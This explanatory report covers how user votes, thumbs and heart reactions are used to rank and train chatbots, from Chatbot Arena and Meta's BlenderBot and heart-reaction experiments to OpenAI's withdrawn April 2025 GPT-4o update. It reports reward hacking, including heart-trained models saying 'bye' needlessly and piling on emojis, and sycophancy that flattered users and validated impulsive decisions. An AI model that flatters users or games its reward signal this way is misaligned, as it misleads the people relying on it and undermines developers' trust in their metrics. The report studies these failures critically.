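Suppose model A wins 70% of its battles against B, and B wins 70% against C. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which means A is predicted to win 84% of battles against C even if the two are never compared directly. Arena displays the scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 10 points means only a 51% chance.

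Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Chatbot Arena* that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The site had about 240,000 votes at the time.

Developers can also train on the votes, either by fitting a reward model to the winning and losing answers or by applying DPO to the pairs. Arena now trains its own reward models based on millions of users' votes and uses them to rank models in a feature called AutoEvals, which it announced in July in its *Product Changelog* (2026). Arena also uses more than five million votes to run Max, a service that chooses which model should answer each prompt.

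### How length and tone sway votes

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. Longer answers may be more useful, or they may just look more thorough, and a vote doesn't distinguish between these reasons. In August 2024 the research group that then ran the site tried to estimate how much of each model's score came from presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) takes the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts a vote from the difference in strength between two models, and adds a term for style:

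P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + *w* × difference in style)

A regression on all the votes estimates the models' strengths and the weight *w* together. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the style term accounts for many of those wins, and the model's estimated strength falls.

LMSYS measured the difference in length as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), then rescaled it. Before rescaling, answers of 40 and 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02. LMSYS calculated the differences in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases the same way, and each difference had its own weight in the regression.

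Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. At that weight, one unit of the rescaled length difference raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% when the two models are equally strong. A model that always writes long answers has this small advantage in nearly every battle. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

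The adjustment can also overcorrect. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and often better, and the regression may then attribute the effect of real quality to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised trials.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression, using a Gemini model to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The number of emojis had almost no effect once the regression accounted for length, formatting and tone. A developer who trained on uncorrected votes could therefore expect longer and more cheerful answers, whether or not they were more useful.

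### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model that same month. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second, but it was not the model Meta released to the public.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently elsewhere. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

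Ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models had nearly equal scores. Still, adjusting for style lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, which suggests that its advantage came from more than length and formatting.

In an interview that Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg later said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top". He didn't say what data the team had used. The episode is good evidence that a company can tune a model to do well in this kind of vote, but not that Meta trained on Arena's own records.

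### Training on Arena data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how training on Arena data affects a model. Several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same settings and about 166,000 examples each, varying only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

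The researchers then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's operator had selected from users' questions. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

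The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena.

The operator, LMArena, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would rise on the real leaderboard. This objection is fair. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on this data.

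MMLU is also a weak test of the broader conclusion because its multiple-choice questions don't test open-ended conversation. The Arena data could have made the model better at conversation in general without raising its MMLU score. A fourth copy trained on conversations from another source would have helped settle this.

The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning rather than a method that learns from both winning and losing answers. It therefore shows the value of training on the kinds of prompts and answers found on Arena, but not how much more a developer could gain from the votes.

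Some of that value may come from seeing the same questions in advance. Singh and colleagues examined prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. The topics are also unrepresentative of what people ask elsewhere. The set of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. A company that trains on this data fits its model to people who choose to compare chatbots, many of whom are software developers.

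### Private tests and unequal access

A company can also fit a model to voters without training on their data, by testing several versions and releasing the one voters like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. LMArena published scores only for models that companies released.

Luck accounts for part of the benefit. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between those two scores.

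LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise by picking the highest one.

The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. In one passage, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes come in.

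However, LMArena's estimate covers only luck, while the simulated variants also differed in how much voters liked them. LMArena sees picking the best-liked version as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Picking it is a benefit only if the version voters like most is also the most useful, and the Maverick episode gives some reason to doubt this.

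Private tests also give companies more data. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

LMArena replied that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. It also said that open models had 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the distribution is fair.

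Arena's current policy still lets a developer test several versions of a model privately and sends the results only to that developer. The site now labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release, which reduces the role of luck. A company that launches a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena version and the released version are identical.

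### Voters become stricter

Newer votes may not mean quite the same thing as older ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

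The researchers tracked individual voters by network address and found that they became harsher over time. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. The most likely explanation is that people had become used to better models. Yet among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend.

A developer training on old records can combine paired choices from different years with some confidence, but a "both are bad" vote from 2023 reflects a lower standard than one from 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose correcting for this using votes from the same month on other unchanged models. Their correction cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

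Rankings can also be fragile when models are close. Huang and colleagues (2026), cited in the same paper, found that removing a handful of preferences can change which model comes first. This makes manipulation a concern, since anyone can vote. Hiding the models' names makes it harder to favour a particular company, but only if voters can't recognise a model from its answers. In a large training set, a few dishonest votes probably do less harm than a preference most voters share, such as the one for longer answers.

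### Choosing code by inserting it: Copilot Arena

People visit Arena to compare chatbots, and they rarely have to use the answer they vote for. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison into Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. Its free extension shows code suggestions from two different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the upper suggestion, pressing Shift+Tab inserts the lower one, and the insertion counts as the vote. A programmer who likes neither can keep typing.

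Each vote is therefore both a paired choice and an acceptance. It shows that the programmer thought the winning suggestion was worth putting in the file, and the record also includes the losing one.

In three months the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions but collected only 11,604 votes, from 1,642 users. Programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion when they had to wait longer, so Chi and colleagues chose pairs of models partly for speed, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. They also showed both suggestions at the same time and in random order, so that neither speed nor position would favour either model.

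They then ranked ten models from the votes and compared the result with other rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Compared with Copilot Arena | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 0.48 |
| Three fixed coding benchmarks | −0.15 to 0.10 |

These figures are rough because each comparison included at most ten models, and the gap between 0.62 and 0.48 could easily be due to chance. However, a developer could learn almost nothing from the benchmarks about which model these programmers would prefer.

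Chi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the tasks. Coding benchmarks often use self-contained, competition-style problems, but such problems made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. Programmers more often wanted help with the parts of a website or application, and most requests were to fill a gap in existing code. On Chatbot Arena, only 40% of coding prompts included code, and 2.6% were requests to fill a gap.

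The type of task affected the results much more than the programming language did. Between website and application work and algorithm problems, 31% of the win rates between models changed substantially, compared with only 7% between Python and other languages. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rank higher on the benchmarks than in these programmers' votes, possibly because the models had been trained on too many competition-style problems.

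Copilot Arena's votes record which code a user inserted, but not whether it stayed in the file. Chi and colleagues left measuring that to future work.

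## Heart reactions as a training signal at Meta AI

Meta has published an unusual amount about training on the thumbs and emoji that users leave on individual answers. An early attempt was BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it opened to US adults in August 2022.

### Thumbs and trolls at BlenderBot

The BlenderBot 3 site collected feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every message from the bot (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). A user who pressed thumbs-down picked a reason, such as "nonsensical" or "rude", and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Users could untick a box if they didn't want to share a conversation.

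*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Roughly 2% of the bot's messages got a thumbs-up and another 2% a thumbs-down. In about a quarter of the conversations, a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages, usually because the user was insulting the bot or trying to provoke it. The feedback was also noisy. Crowdworkers judged a sample of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical and rated 53% of them as good.

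Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, proposed a filter for trolls, their word for users who give careless or deliberately bad input. It relies on trolls giving bad input repeatedly. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. The filter removes all data from users who disagree with the classifier too often, and only the labels that conflict with its predictions from everyone else.

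The researchers tested the filter on small training sets in which half the users were simulated trolls who gave 80% of their messages the wrong label, safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on all the data had an error rate of 31%, and the filter reduced this to 12%. With only honest users, the rate was 4%. But when the trolls sent only hard-to-spot offensive messages and labelled them all safe, the filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%.

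On real feedback from BlenderBot's users, filtering out unreliable users raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, even though there were only 23,000 of these labels and about 94,000 user ratings. The test somewhat favoured the second model because crowdworkers had also labelled the test messages.

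Xu and colleagues then used a reward model to label the bot's past messages as good or bad, including those that nobody had reacted to. They trained a new model, BlenderBot 3x, to make the good messages more likely and the bad ones less likely. Extending the labels mattered because training a smaller version directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had brought no significant gain.

After three rounds of this training, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of responses as good, up from 85.3%. In 957 live conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, compared with 2.12% for the older model. These improvements can't be attributed to users' feedback alone, because Meta also trained the final reward model on crowdworkers' labels and existing safety datasets.

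### Why hearts

Three years after BlenderBot's launch, Han and colleagues tried something similar on Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to add a heart. The researchers admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". They wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction.

To check the last requirement, the researchers looked at whether the reactions new users gave on their first day were related to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. They used a regression to estimate how the odds of returning (the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning) changed with each ten-point rise in the percentage of messages that got a given reaction.

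| Reaction | Change in the odds of returning |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

Heart reactions were slightly more informative than the other signals, and thumbs-down reactions were nearly as informative in the opposite direction. The researchers read messages that had received hearts and found they tended to be warm and encouraging.

None of this shows that earning more hearts makes people come back. The regression controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts people sent on the first day, but it can't account for everything about a person. Someone who wants company from a chatbot may give hearts and return the next week for the same reason. In that case, getting an extra heart from them would not change how often they returned.

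Even if the relationship were causal, the predicted effect on whether users return would be very small. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a heart, so a rise of ten percentage points is far more than a new model could achieve. The study's best result was a rise from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the regression counts hearts per message, that rise would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

### One heart in a thousand messages

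About one in 1,000 messages received a heart, so a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts in their training set to 10%, or 100,000 out of a million examples. If those 100,000 messages were all different, they came from a pool of about 100 million.

The classifier is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, adapted to output *p*, the probability that the message gets a heart. Its loss for one example is

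−log *p* if the message got a heart, and −log(1 − *p*) if it did not.

If the model predicts a 0.2 probability of a heart, the loss is 1.61 if the user gave one and 0.22 if not. Developers can also train on single reactions without a reward model, as described in a later section, but Meta needed scores for new answers that no user had seen.

Hearts are much more common in the training set than in ordinary use, so the classifier's predictions are far too high for real traffic. The odds of a heart are 1 to 9 in the training set and 1 to 999 in ordinary use, which is 111 times lower. If Meta sampled the messages without hearts evenly, a prediction can be corrected by dividing its odds by 111. For example, a prediction of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 111. The corrected probability is 1/112, or about 0.9%, which is still about nine times the average. The correction preserves the order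 of the scores, so the raw scores work for ranking.

It also does nothing about what a missing heart means. Applied to hearts, the model from Wang and colleagues would read:

P(heart) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

Suppose 90% of users like a correct conversion of cups into grams, and one in 2,000 of those gives it a heart. Suppose only 60% like a gushing good-night message, but one in 200 of those gives it a heart. Then 0.045% of all users give the conversion a heart, and 0.3% give the good-night message one. A classifier trained on hearts would score the message almost seven times higher, although fewer people liked it. Wang and colleagues developed a method for separating how many users like a response from how often those users react to it. They tested it by hiding labels in existing sets of ratings, so how well it would work on real hearts is still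 unknown.

A heart also differs from a paired choice because there is no rejected reply to compare it with. The user may have been reacting to the last message, an earlier one, or the conversation as a whole because it was pleasant. Han and colleagues tested the effect of removing the paired reply, using Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. They kept one reply from each pair at random, labelled it "accepted" or "rejected", and trained a reward model on these single replies. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This is encouraging, but people had judged every reply in that dataset, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when 999 out of 1,000 messages get no reaction.

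On new data, the heart classifier gave a hearted message a higher score than an unhearted one 85% of the time. It may have done this partly by recognising the type of conversation, since hearts cluster in friendly chats, recommendations and personal writing. The classifier was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

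### Predicting hearts before release

Meta first used the classifier to predict how users would respond to a new model. The researchers had ten previously A/B-tested versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged the classifier's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions from live users.

With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, though even 0.80 is strong. A more serious limitation is that Meta hadn't trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the correlation might not hold under reward hacking. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block bad releases only together with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

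### Three reward models at once

The researchers next used the classifier and two other reward models to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The helpfulness model was trained on labelers' choices between pairs of ordinary answers, and the safety model on labelers' judgements of harmful ones. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness weight was always 0.7 and the safety weight 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 for a baseline model, 0.1 for a "moderate" one and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one. Hearts therefore made up 9% of the total weight in the moderate model (0.1 of 1.1) and 23% in the aggressive one (0.3 of 1.3).

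Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that combining reward models for different qualities makes it hard to weight each one properly. Han and colleagues tried several weights and compared the results.

The researchers adapted their training method from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, 2024), which addresses reward hacking and conflicting objectives. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, the reward model for that prompt set scores them, and the policy learns from the best one, subject to a KL penalty. Training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each and took one or two days on 256 high-end chips.

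Best-of-four selection can amplify a small preference quickly. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers contain a certain phrase and the reward model always scores those answers highest. At least one of four answers contains the phrase 3.9% of the time, so the phrase is almost four times as common in the selected answers as in the policy's normal output. The next round starts from a policy trained on those selections.

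### The live test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three models and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

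The classifier correctly predicted the direction of the change. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one, somewhat more than the actual rate of heart reactions did. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Meta had checked beforehand that the classifier had little preference for long answers, and the Chatbot Arena votes suggest this was a wise precaution.

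Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The scores fell by 0.07 and 0.25 points. If these drops were the same on every prompt, labelers would prefer the baseline's answers to the moderate model's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive model's about 56% of the time. The aggressive model was therefore noticeably less helpful, as scored by the reward model, while receiving 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

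The moderate model's gain in hearts is also less certain than the paper suggests. The significance test assumes that each prompt is an independent trial, but Meta assigned users to the models, not individual prompts, and a user can send several prompts. Most users never give hearts, while some give them freely, so a few enthusiastic users who happen to land in one group can raise its rate of hearts by themselves. The true margin of error is therefore wider than the reported one.

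Correlation between reactions from the same user could change the conclusion for the moderate model. Its p-value was 0.034, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result would stop being significant if the true variance were 17% larger than assumed. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of just 0.02 would increase the variance that much. The aggressive model's gain is much more robust, since the variance would have to be about nine times larger for it to lose significance. Counting hearts per user, or resampling whole users instead of prompts, would have settled whether the results were significant.

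### Why the model kept saying goodbye

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. People often use a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note, so the user's leaving explains both the farewell and the heart. The classifier learned only the correlation between the two, and training then made the policy produce farewells whether or not the user was leaving.

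Some of the goodbyes were absurd. In one example, the user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, the user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive model said "Bye!" after each message. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This fits the pattern of ending conversations, since a question invites the user to keep talking.

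The paper reports visible reward hacking in the aggressive model but not in the moderate one, because only the aggressive model repeated itself. That reading is generous, since the share of messages with "bye" had already nearly tripled in the moderate model. More than half of the total increase came between weights of 0 and 0.1.

The farewells explain little of the rise in hearts, however. If a message with "bye" earns twice the average number of hearts, adding "bye" to another 2% of messages should raise the total by only about 2%, far short of 28%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. A habit of agreeing too readily or offering empty encouragement could have earned many more hearts, but unlike "bye", it can't easily be counted by searching for a single word.

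### When refusing is the right answer

Users are unlikely to send a heart when the chatbot correctly refuses to help with something dangerous, so the classifier learned to give some proper refusals low scores.

The BlenderBot filter would not have solved this problem, because it looks for users who label dishonestly or carelessly, and a disappointed user who gives no heart to a refusal is being sincere. Han and colleagues instead tried using a small safety classifier to remove examples that seemed to reward unsafe behaviour, but this reduced the bias only slightly. They then kept nearly all the data, including the adversarial examples, because this kept training simple and heavy filtering might introduce other biases they hadn't foreseen. They relied on the safety reward model to counteract the problem.

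It did so only in part. Unsafe answers rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the moderate model, and tripling the weight on hearts did not raise the rate further. Leaving the data alone is defensible when the alternative barely helps, but then the heart score shouldn't be used on prompts where refusing may be correct, unless another measure can override it.

### A minimum for helpfulness

A weighted sum can't rule out a response for a low score on one measure, because a high enough score on another makes up for it. Suppose helpfulness and hearts are both scored from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A useful answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts gets a total of 0.62. A needless farewell that scores 0.5 and 0.95 gets a higher total, 0.635.

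Han and colleagues suggest training for hearts only among answers that the helpfulness model scores highly. With a minimum helpfulness score of 0.6, the farewell in this example would be excluded however many hearts it might attract. A farewell would still pass when the user really is saying good night, because it is then a helpful reply.

This looks like a better design than the weighted sum, particularly since Meta's helpfulness and heart models scored separate sets of prompts. In the setup the paper describes, nothing directly checked whether an answer written to win hearts was also useful. But the researchers left the idea for future work, and someone would still have to choose the minimum. A single number for all prompts might not work, because reward models trained on paired choices don't give comparable scores across prompts. Requiring each answer to be at least as helpful as the baseline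 model's answer to the same prompt would avoid that problem.

### Hearts in Meta's later work

Another team at Meta was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, but concluded that such classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

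Several of the reasons match what happened with hearts. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The researchers compare the result to ChatGPT's flattery problem, which the next section covers. Users also gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the model's clarifying questions, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions. Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so a classifier could score well by recognising the activity without judging the answer.

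Nie and colleagues instead based the main reward on trained annotators' choices between pairs of answers. They kept two of the user signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation but not hearts, as extra scores for choosing which of the model's answers to use in supervised fine-tuning.

The annotators' choices didn't remove the risk of reward hacking. On users' conversations, the team's reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the model also used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

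Removing emojis from the text given to the reward model did not stop them from becoming more common in answers. In one experiment, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The same copying may help explain why Meta AI kept saying "Bye!" after the first time.

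## Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Meta had limited the harm from its less helpful models, trained on heart reactions, by testing them on a random sample of users, whereas OpenAI released its update to everyone at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

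### Four days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

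Users had noticed the flattery right away. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that another user begged ChatGPT to stop after it told them "you just said something deep as hell without flinching".

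OpenAI also found that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company admitted it had paid too little attention to how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its users are inclined to do can badly hurt someone deciding whether to stop a treatment or leave a marriage.

### One reward among several

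In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and mentioned thumbs votes as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models. In a longer post on 2 May, it said that the April update had *introduced* a reward based on these votes. Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the votes for a couple of years. The two posts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the votes less directly, for example to choose training examples, but OpenAI did not explain this in either post.

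The second post explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning. They cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The signals chosen and their weights determine what the model learns.

OpenAI did not publish the weights or say how it turned votes into a reward. It probably trained a reward model to predict the votes, as Meta did with heart reactions.

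In its post of 2 May, OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update, taken together, had made its primary reward signal less influential, and that this signal had until then kept sycophancy under control. A new signal can do this without any change to the primary one. Suppose someone asks about the cereal café, and the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. The honest answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI now adds a reward for predicted thumbs-up, with a weight of 0.2, on which the honest answer scores 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. The totals are

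- honest: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86
- flattering: 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.78

The honest answer still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk to 0.08. If two other training changes each reduce the lead by another 0.05, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. None of the three changes would have reversed the order alone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how changes that looked beneficial individually could have done harm together, which is what OpenAI thinks happened.

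The other changes included fresher training data and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. In an early assessment, OpenAI said each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

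Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the teams examining the failed update traced the problem to OpenAI putting too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

Their article also gives a reason to doubt that the votes explain everything. OpenAI had restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG anyway because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else had already made ChatGPT flattering, and the votes made an existing problem worse.

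Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The conversations they describe took place over several months, so the April 2025 update, which was live for about four days, can't account for most of the cases.

### Why the checks passed

OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, combines the promising ones and then evaluates the combined model. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They gave these to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

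The offline tests, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users who want harmful help, but sycophancy harms people who have asked for nothing dangerous. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI's launch process did not include one, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

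OpenAI has experienced staff chat with each new model before launch, and some of them said that HH "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's post says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user in over-the-top language and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if staff talked about the problem without recording it as a formal objection. OpenAI launched HH despite its testers' unease because users in the A/B test liked it.

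OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked. The A/B test measured thumbs votes, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it also earns one in the test, so the model could have done well by giving either better advice or more compliments.

An A/B test of this kind can show that a reward model has learned something users don't like, because the predicted votes rise and the real ones don't. But it can't show that something users like is bad for them, and running it on more people would have given OpenAI the same answer with a smaller margin of error.

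Choosing one of a few versions made things worse because it favoured the version that pleased users most. Companies select in the same way when they test private variants on Arena.

The test may have been right about the average user. The people who complained were ChatGPT's most vocal users, not a random sample, and many others may have enjoyed the compliments. Another possible explanation, from OpenAI's first post, is that the company had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that is pleasant on the first day can be irritating or harmful by the twentieth, and a short test measures only the first reaction.

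### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The first post also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities.

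Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix, and that fully solving the problem would take substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, explains that changing a system prompt is easy but has a limited effect, so the company trained GPT-5 by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. The card also reports the results, where lower is better.

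| Model | Sycophancy score in offline tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. Unlike the April tests, these counted sycophantic answers in a random sample, whether or not the user minded them.

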